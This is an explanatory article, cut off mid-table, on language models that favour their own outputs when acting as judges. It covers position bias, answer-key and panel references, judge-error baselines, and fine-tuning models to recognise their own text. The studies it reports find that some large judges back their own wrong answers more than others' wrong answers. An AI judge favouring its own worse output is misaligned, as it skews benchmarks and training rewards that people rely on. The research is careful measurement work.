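# Language models that favor their own outputs when judging, compared with human self-serving bias

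## How language models judge text, and what it means to favor one's own

Self-preference is a language model's tendency, when grading text, to rate its own output above text by other models or people. It matters because language models now do much of the grading of language models. A model in this role is called a judge. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for assessing them, then returns a score or picks the better answer. Often the same model wrote one of the answers earlier, in response to a different prompt. Since 2023 researchers have studied whether judges assess such answers fairly.

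Researchers turned to language models as judges for lack of good alternatives. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it can't tell whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is engaging. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer can take many forms. People can judge such answers, but this takes time and money. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions of their benchmark MT-Bench. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gathered about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity*. The list prices of those models ran from 15 cents to 5 dollars per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of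 one), so even at the top price, reading a 1,500-token comparison costs less than a cent.

Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers. Companies also use judges to evaluate the output of their own products, and the results can determine which version of a system they deploy. Norman and colleagues report hundreds of documented deployments of this kind. Developers also use a judge's preferences as the reward when training another model or the next version of the same one.

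### Comparing two texts and scoring one

Language models judge text in two main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues published prompts for both. In the pairwise prompt, they instruct the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then output A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The single-answer prompt is nearly the same, except that the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10.

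In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 6 models takes 15 pairings per question and comparing 20 takes 190. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the experimenter changes the judge.

The easiest way to get a verdict is to read the letter or number that the judge writes. A finer reading is possible because a language model computes, at every step, a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.20, with the rest scattered over other tokens. Dropping the rest and rescaling gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, a fairly strong preference for A. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators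 Really Narcissists?*, write this preference score as

s_J(x, A, B) = P_J(vote = A | x, A, B),

where J is the judge and x is the question. If A is always the judge's own answer, the average of s over many questions is the judge's self-preference score against that opponent, and 0.5 means no preference either way.

The same method works for ratings. Suppose a judge rates two texts on a scale of 1 to 5, and its most probable rating for both is 4. For the first text it puts 0.7 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, for an average of 4.3. For the second it puts 0.7 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 3, for an average of 3.7. The most probable ratings tie, but the averages differ. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using collections of answers with known human preferences, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. To make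 ratings comparable with pairwise choices, an experimenter can divide the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of the two ratings. If the first text is the judge's own, that gives 4.3 / 8.0, or about 0.54.

These probabilities are much less informative when a judge reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning has usually committed it to a verdict by the time it states one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) says the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it." Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning narrows the spread of the probabilities.

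### Position bias, and asking twice

A judge can show position bias, meaning that its choice between two texts depends on which one it sees first. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first, calling it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other one, now shown first, for the same reason. To measure this bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

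Position bias can pass for self-preference. If an experimenter always shows the judge's own answer first, a judge that likes the first slot will seem to like itself. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and combine the results. Here is an invented case:

| Order shown | Probability given to the judge's own text | Written verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own text first | 0.80 | Own text |
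| Own text second | 0.30 | Other text |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | Tie |

The first row alone suggests strong self-preference, and the second suggests the opposite. Their average, 0.55, shows a slight preference for the judge's own text, and the first slot adds 0.25 to whichever text is in it.

Written verdicts can't be averaged, so researchers need a rule for combining the results from the two orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and treat inconsistent results as a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also record a tie when the two verdicts name different winners, but they count a win when one verdict names a winner and the other is a tie. The second rule produces fewer ties from the same verdicts, so win rates computed under the two rules aren't strictly comparable.

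Averaging a model's choices over both orders of two texts cancels the effect of position, but it doesn't show which text the model prefers if the model chose by position alone. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that when the order of two news summaries was swapped, GPT-4 picked a different summary 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Meta's Llama 2 89%. For Llama 2, the text rather than its position determined the choice in only about one comparison in nine.

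Newer judges show less position bias on the whole. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering are almost immune. That may not hold for judging, because two of the three reasoning models that Norman and colleagues singled out in advance, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.083 and 0.094. Their measure also lets errors toward the first slot and errors toward the second cancel out, so a judge can score near zero even if its verdicts often change when the answers are swapped.

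Language models still have difficulty choosing between texts of similar quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, held the length of summaries fixed and forced four judges to choose between them. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favored the summary next to the source article, so moving the article was enough to switch some judges from preferring the first summary to preferring the second. Letting judges answer "Equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

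The way an experimenter reads the verdict can also inflate measured position bias. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied small open models whose answers did not always begin with a verdict. On 924 pairs where the answer began with something else, they compared the probabilities of the two verdict tokens anyway, as some common evaluation software does. With this method, the judge's choice flipped on 90% of the pairs when the two responses were swapped, compared with 48% when the verdict was taken from its written answer. Nearly all of the flips favored whichever response came first. In most conditions the judge's measured accuracy barely changed, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

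### What a verdict is checked against

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined very high repeatability with strong position bias. To check whether a judge is right, a researcher needs an independent reference verdict to compare with the judge's choice.

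The most reliable reference is a correct answer, because when one of two answers is right and the other wrong, there is no dispute about which is better. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems with known solutions, multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks where they could run the code. This approach covers only a narrow range of tasks, and judges are most useful on open-ended questions that have no answer key.

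For those questions the traditional reference is human opinion, which is noisy. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Such percentages also overstate how good a judge is, because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85% of the time but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

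The third option is to use the judgments of other models. In one experiment, Roytburg and colleagues took the majority vote of three models that had written neither of the texts and were not the judge under test. In another, on news summaries, they used a single stronger model, GPT-5, after checking its prompt against a small set of human ratings. A panel is cheap and does not judge its own answers, but its members are also language models and may share the judge's preferences. Evidence of bias is therefore weaker when the judge is compared with a panel than when it is compared with an answer key.

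### The first reports

Zheng and colleagues raised the issue in June 2023, calling it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared the win rates that model judges gave six models with those that people gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, they wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias." Later discussions often repeat the two percentages without this caveat.

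A few months later, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on answers to 50 questions and reported an "egocentric bias". GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 58%, where random choice would have given 24%. Several other models fell below that rate. Koo and colleagues noted that the figure may overstate the bias of a model like ChatGPT, whose answers may have been better than those of its rivals.

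*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) studied 20 evaluators that scored a summary by adding up the log-probabilities a model assigned to the summary's words, given the source article or a reference summary. These evaluators were not judges in the sense used here, because the models were not asked for an opinion. Scores tended to be highest when the same model had written the summary, especially when the evaluator used the article alone. Some of this preference is close to built in, since a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

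Later researchers interpreted these early figures more cautiously. Chen and colleagues found that much of capable models' self-preference is justified because their answers are better. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own bad answers with their votes for equally bad answers by other models, and attributed much of the apparent bias to ordinary judging error. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on unlabeled selections of story elements. Most of the models gave their own selections higher average scores, but the advantage largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored.

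### What "self" means here

Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model's favoring its own outputs over texts from other models and from humans. In what they call the prosaic reading of the term, "self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text and judged it. The definition does not require the model to have any notion of itself or to recognize the text as its own. It covers both a judge that picks its own right answer over a rival's wrong one and a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one. Only the second case is harmful self-preference, meaning a preference for one's own output when it is worse according to a reference verdict.

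Language models that favor their own outputs are compared with people because people also often judge evidence, credit and fairness in ways that favor themselves, and because the early papers took their terms from research on that human bias. To justify the comparison, researchers would have to show that models favor their own text more than quality and ordinary error explain, that they do so because the text is their own, and that the cause resembles whatever causes the bias in people.

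## Deserved and undeserved preference for one's own answers

A judge that usually chooses its own answers may simply have written better ones. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. QwQ-32B chose its own 93.0% of the time. A panel of three uninvolved models chose QwQ's answers almost as often, in 92.4% of cases, so by the panel's standard nearly all of QwQ's preference for its own answers was deserved. Llama also preferred QwQ's answers, in 87.6% of cases.

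How often a judge chooses its own answer also depends on which model wrote the other answer. Chen and colleagues, a separate group, used 500 mathematics problems in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, published the same year. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86.4% of the time when the other came from the small model Mistral-7B, and 15.8% of the time when it came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Ties and inconsistent verdicts also lower the rate. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer in only 1.7% of comparisons on the same problems, but this is hardly evidence of fairness, because its verdicts were right only about half the time.

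### Questions with a right answer

Chen and colleagues used checkable tasks from three benchmarks: the 500 competition problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the short Python exercises in MBPP+. They tested 11 judges from the Qwen and Llama families and Google's Gemma family. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Earlier studies had often given each judge a different set of opponents, which made the judges hard to compare.

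To check the verdicts, they kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. When both answers are right, a judge can reasonably choose on style, and when both are wrong, there is no correct choice. On the remaining questions, self-preference is legitimate if the judge's own answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately. The correlation between the share of problems a model solved and the share of its verdicts that were right was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Better solvers also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. For the strong models, most of this preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one answer was right, its own was right 97% of the time on MATH500, 84% on MMLU and 85% on MBPP+. For Llama-3.2-3B,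 the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged questions that it had got wrong and its opponent had got right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. The same judge can be right in 97% of the verdicts where it prefers itself and also back 86% of its mistakes, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose a judge is right on 190 questions and wrong on 10, and prefers its own answer on 180 of the 190 and 8 of the 10. It chose itself 188 times, and 180 of those choices (96%) were deserved, but it also backed 8 of its 10 mistakes (80%). A strong model can therefore have a very high rate of harmful self-preference and still do little damage to an average score, because it makes few mistakes.

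The 86% is also less reliable than it looks, because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. The rate was 100% against each of the five weaker ones, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a much weaker one solves, so the 100% figures are based on very few cases. Roytburg and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, list only 20 such examples for this judge on MATH500. Another strong model, Llama-3.3-70B, was also among the better judges of mathematics but backed its own wrong answers only 34% of the time.

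On MMLU, the choice of opponent made an even larger difference. Qwen2.5-72B always preferred its own wrong answer to a right one from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, but did so only 21% of the time against GPT-4o. A weak model can guess the right letter on a multiple-choice question and explain it badly. A judge that rejects such an answer is wrong according to the answer key, but may be reacting to the poor explanation rather than to who wrote it.

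Chen and colleagues found that a model's rate of backing its own mistakes rose with its ability on MATH500 and MMLU, but only weakly on MBPP+. They interpret this as overconfidence, though a simpler explanation is possible. The judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning (letting them reason first lowered the rate), so they had to rely on much the same knowledge that had produced the mistake. A model that thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney will mark "Sydney" as correct no matter who wrote it. A strong model's mistakes would also tend to be on hard questions, where the right answer is difficult to spot. Neither effect involves favoring oneself, and checking verdicts against an answer key can't distinguish them from favoritism.

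### Open-ended questions and a panel of models

For open-ended questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold judgments". They measured a judge's bias as the difference between how often it preferred its own answers and how often the majority of these three models preferred them. They tested this on 500 examples each of general instructions (from AlpacaEval), questions that invite false answers, and translations from German to English.

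The reasoning behind it is that a judge's score for a text is roughly the quality of the text plus the judge's bias toward it. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and b is the bias toward its own, the probability that the judge prefers its own answer is σ(δ + b). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer the answer with probability σ(δ). The measure is the average of

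σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The same bias can produce very different gaps. With b = 0.5 and equally good answers (δ = 0), the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, a gap of 12 points. If the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.97, a gap of 2 points. So QwQ-32B's gap of 0.6 points is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because its answers were so much better than Llama's that even a biased judge would have shown a small gap.

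Comparing judges with a panel changes some conclusions. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, but the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, so a comparison of the two models alone would suggest that Qwen slightly favored itself. The gap between judge and panel was much larger for the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate of preferring its own answers exceeded the panel's by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, which seems to be the opposite of what the other group found with mathematics problems.

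The panel is not very exact. On 100 questions checked by people, it gave Llama-3.1-70B a 66% win rate over Llama-3.1-8B, close to the human annotators' 63%. But the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 verdicts. With those win rates, they would agree on about 54 by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.43. Errors that cancel out have little effect on the overall gap, but a gap of two or three points could be due to the panel's errors.

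The treatment of ties also affects the result here. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it preferred its own in both orders in 51.8% of comparisons and Llama's in both orders in 1.8%. In the rest, its choice changed with the order. If those comparisons are excluded, it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, well above the panel's 88.0%. If they are counted as ties, it chose its own answer much less often than the panel did. These results support little more than Chen, Wang and colleagues' claim that the model may favor itself.

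### Subtracting ordinary judging error

Roytburg and colleagues took the comparison with a reference verdict apart to see where the gap comes from. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better. Let LSP be the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer when it is better, and ILSP the same probability when it is worse. ("LSP" and "ILSP" stand for legitimate and illegitimate self-preference, and the second is what is here called harmful.) The judge's overall probability of choosing itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the share it deserves, gives

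Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The first term is how often the judge's own answer is worse but the judge picks it, and the second is how often its own answer is better but the judge rejects it. Suppose Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.5 and LSP is 0.9. The first term is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.14. As a check, the judge picks its own answer with probability 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, which is 0.14 more than the 0.6 probability that its answer is better.

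Because the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other, it can give strange results for a bad judge. If a judge flips a coin, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. Its bias is then 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 if its own answers are better only 5% of the time, and −0.45 if they are better 95% of the time. The judge has no preference in either case, so the sign and size of the result depend entirely on how often its own answers are better.

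That is close to what happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the data from *Beyond the Surface*, it gave its own worse answers an average probability of 49.8%, almost exactly chance. The panel rarely rated its answers above those of a model 140 times its size, so guessing was enough to produce a gap of more than 40 points.

Looking at ILSP alone doesn't solve the problem, since a judge that guesses will choose its own worse answer half the time. What's needed is a control that is just as hard to judge but in which the judge's own answer does not appear. Roytburg and colleagues find one for each question in four steps. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than its opponent's. They look for another model whose answer to that question was also worse than the same opponent's. They show the judge this third answer against the opponent's. Then they subtract the probability that the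 judge gives the third model's bad answer from the probability it gave its own:

Δs = s(own worse answer against the opponent's) − s(another model's worse answer against the opponent's).

If several models qualify, the researchers average over them. The probability the judge gives to other models' bad answers is the baseline for judge error. Δs is how much more probability the judge gives to its own bad answers, and this excess could be specific to its own text. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, so Δs was 20.0 points.

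They applied this to 37,448 pairs, repeating four earlier studies with 16 models. In their main results table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task keep a surplus that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance might produce two or three such results in 54 tests, but not 28. In 21 combinations the surplus is zero or negative, meaning the judge was no more likely to back its own bad answers than anyone else's.

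The paper reports that judge error explains 89.6% of measured harmful self-preference. This figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations, leaving out four on news summaries. A negative surplus produces a reduction of more than 100%, so judges that lean away from their own mistakes offset judges that lean toward them in the average. The judges in those 50 combinations gave their own worse answers a probability of 39% on average, and about 5 points of that was surplus. By either calculation, most of what earlier studies measured was ordinary error, but some judges had a surplus of 20 points or more.

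For general instructions, the baseline almost reverses the ranking from *Beyond the Surface*. All three judges below compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | Gap between judge and panel (points) | Probability given to own worse answers | Surplus over other models' worse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
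| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model looked by far the most biased, but all of that apparent bias disappears. The larger models looked nearly fair, but they did prefer their own worse answers to other models' worse answers. The net gap hid this preference because their answers were seldom worse and because they sometimes underrated their good ones.

### Where a surplus remains

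On the tasks with checkable answers, the surplus is concentrated in the largest Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows it in percentage points and includes one small model for comparison. The last column averages the three tasks under a stricter version of the test, in which the other model's answer had to reach the same wrong conclusion as the judge's.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | Same wrong conclusion |
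|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 | −4.8 |

The stricter test accounts for a judge that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia by comparing answers that contain the same mistake. If the mistaken belief were the whole explanation, the judge would back any answer that said "Sydney", and the surplus would vanish in this test. It did for eight of the 11 judges. The three large models still showed a surplus several times the standard error, so something about how they had written the answer, as well as what it concluded, made them prefer it.

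GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite result. Panickssery and colleagues had used these two models in their 2024 study of news summaries, which did much to establish the idea that models favor their own text. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the study, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better, the two models gave their own worse summaries a probability of 47% to 50% and other models' worse summaries 67% to 70%. The surplus was between −18 and −23 points, so on this measure both models favored their own worse summaries less than those of other models.

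I would be wrong to take that as proof of modesty, though, and the reason is a weakness in the baseline.

 

"Worse" means only "worse than the opponent's summary", and two summaries that both lose to a third can still differ greatly in quality. The comparison summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. If those were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would have given them a higher probability too. The baseline is more trustworthy for mathematics problems, where both answers are wrong outright rather than just worse than a third. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their comparison models had similar win rates overall (a correlation of 0.85), but this doesn't guarantee a good match on any single text.

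Small samples also limit these results. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point surplus on MATH500 is based on 20 examples, and Qwen2.5-32B's surplus is based on 24. The MMLU figures are somewhat more reliable because they are based on 50 to 66 examples for the three large models.

### Answers of equal quality

A different approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two models outside the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25.

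The two raters' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the threshold. Averaging their scores helps. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality also agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were chosen to be difficult. Still, in many pairs labeled "equal", one answer is probably better.

Yang and colleagues showed each judge its own answer next to one of equal quality, in both orders, and counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when the two answers came from other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score of the 20 judges, +0.307, from choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, from a rate of 19.3% and a baseline of 42.2%.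 Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three scored near zero.

Seven of the 20 models failed the study's competence test, which required a judge to pick the clearly better answer in at least 80 of 100 easy pairs. Four of them, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did little better than chance. This is surprising for such capable models, and may be related to a prompt that demanded only a single letter. Among the 13 that passed, six favored themselves, five favored others and two scored near zero. The scores by type of task are unreliable because two tables in the paper contradict each other. For text generation, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has a score of 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in the other.

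Yang and colleagues say that their baseline removes a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, and leaves pure self-preference. It doesn't, as a short calculation shows. Take two answers, X and Y, by other models. The baseline includes this pair twice, once with X as the designated answer and once with Y. If the judge picks X in both orders, the first entry counts as a success and the second as a failure. If it picks Y both times, the reverse happens. If its choice changes with the order, both entries fail. So each pair contributes either one success out of two or none, and

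baseline = C / 2,

where C is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same text in both orders. It makes no difference which text the judge chose or why. The baseline can never exceed 0.5, and the highest one reported is 0.434. The paper lists far fewer pairs than a full count would produce, so the researchers probably took a sample, but the expected value is the same as long as the designated answer was picked at random.

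A judge that always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so C is 1 and its baseline is 0.5. If it writes the longest answers, it always chooses its own and scores +0.5, but if it writes the shortest, it never does and scores −0.5. It applies the same rule in both cases and ignores authorship. The baseline corrects for inconsistency, because a judge whose choices keep changing will rarely choose any answer twice, but it does not correct for a preference for length.

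The scores therefore show which judges tend to choose their own answers over others that the raters considered equal. They can't show whether LongCat-Flash-Chat favors its own work or just prefers the kind of answer it writes, or whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrates its own work or prefers a style it doesn't use. Removing the effect of these preferences would require a baseline with answers by other models that share the relevant features of the judge's own, such as length and layout.

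### Whether stronger models favor themselves more

These studies seem to disagree about the effect of capability because they measure different things. Stronger models choose their own answers more often, mainly because those answers are better. Their verdicts usually differ less, on net, from the reference verdicts, because they have fewer bad answers to overrate. But when they do give a bad answer, they are often more likely than weaker models to prefer it.

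The decomposition shows how the last two can both be true. Suppose a weak model's answers are worse half the time, and it gives those worse answers a probability of 0.4. Its unearned credit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A strong model's answers are worse only a tenth of the time, but it gives those worse answers a probability of 0.8. Its unearned credit is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, less than half as much, although it is twice as likely to favor its own answer when that answer is worse. Someone averaging over thousands of ordinary questions would prefer the strong judge, but might not if they cared mostly about the cases in which the model is wrong.

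Once the judge-error baseline is subtracted, the surplus grows with size among the Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU it rises steadily from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. The Gemma family shows no such clear pattern, with −5.9 points for the 9B model and 0.9 for the 27B. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference score. DeepSeek-V3-0324, one of the best writers in their test, scored close to zero. The growth with size in the Qwen2.5 models may come from how that family was trained. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

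### What the surplus could be

No one told the judges in these experiments which answer was theirs, so if a judge treats its own text differently, the cause has to be something in the text. The judge might recognize its own writing and favor it for that reason. It might find the text easy to predict, or like phrases and layouts that it tends to produce. Or it might find an argument convincing because it would make that kind of argument itself. The controls described so far don't rule out any of these explanations.

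Chen, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that style affects how much a judge favors its own answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style before the judge saw them. The gap between judge and panel fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, which should make them write and judge more alike. The gaps fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and from 2.1 to 1.1. But they didn't subtract the judge-error baseline in either experiment, and a rewrite that hides style may also hide signs of authorship. The results could therefore mean either that a judge likes its own style or that it uses that style to recognize its own answers.

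The surplus also varies widely by task. Llama-3.3-70B had a surplus of 23 points on MMLU and slightly below zero on MATH500. It scored −0.151 in the test by Yang and colleagues, where it tended to prefer other models' answers. Gemma-2-9B had a surplus of 22.9 points on general instructions and −5.9 on MMLU. A general preference for its own answers should push a judge in the same direction on every task, unless it recognizes those answers only on some tasks. A preference for particular features would produce this variation, since those features help an answer on one task and hurt it on another.

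A judge that shows no undeserved preference for its own answers may still recognize them. It could ignore their authorship or even score them lower because of it. To find out whether authorship affects the scores, researchers have to measure recognition directly, or change it and see whether the preference changes too.

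## The case that models favor text because they recognize it

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it, and later researchers have built on this explanation. The argument has three premises: models can tell their own text from text by others, changing this ability also changes their self-preference, and no third factor explains why the two change together. If all three are true, recognition causes self-preference, and hiding who wrote a text should make a judge fairer. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the correlation alone doesn't prove the causal claim, and they called their results initial evidence.

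### The 2024 experiment

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Human-written summaries are one sentence long in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7B version of Llama 2 each summarized every article in the same format. The researchers then showed a model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. They averaged the probabilities each model gave its own summary over both orders of presentation to get a recognition score and a preference score, with 0.5 meaning chance.

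When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance overall. All three did best when the other summary was written by a person, and Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human ones. The task was harder when the models saw one summary at a time and were asked whether they had written it. GPT-4 answered no for almost every summary, including its own, while the other two answered yes for almost every one.

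Even when a model can pick its own text out of a pair, it may rely little on knowledge of its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this small Meta model used length as a clue. (Nina Panickssery co-wrote this paper; Arjun Panickssery led the study of summaries.) When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from other models'.

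To see whether GPT-4's preference was deserved, Panickssery and colleagues had 20 people make 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. People chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-4 favored its own more strongly than they did. However, its surplus preference for its own summaries became negative when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the judge-error baseline, so there may have been no favoritism for recognition to explain.

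### Training a model to recognize itself

To test whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Each training example contained an article and two summaries, and the correct output was the number of the model's own summary. They used 2, 10 or 500 examples and tested the models on articles held back from training. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random.

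Some of the scores were:

| Model and extra training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition (XSUM, 500 examples) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition (CNN/DailyMail, 500 examples) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
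| GPT-3.5, longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, more vowels (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

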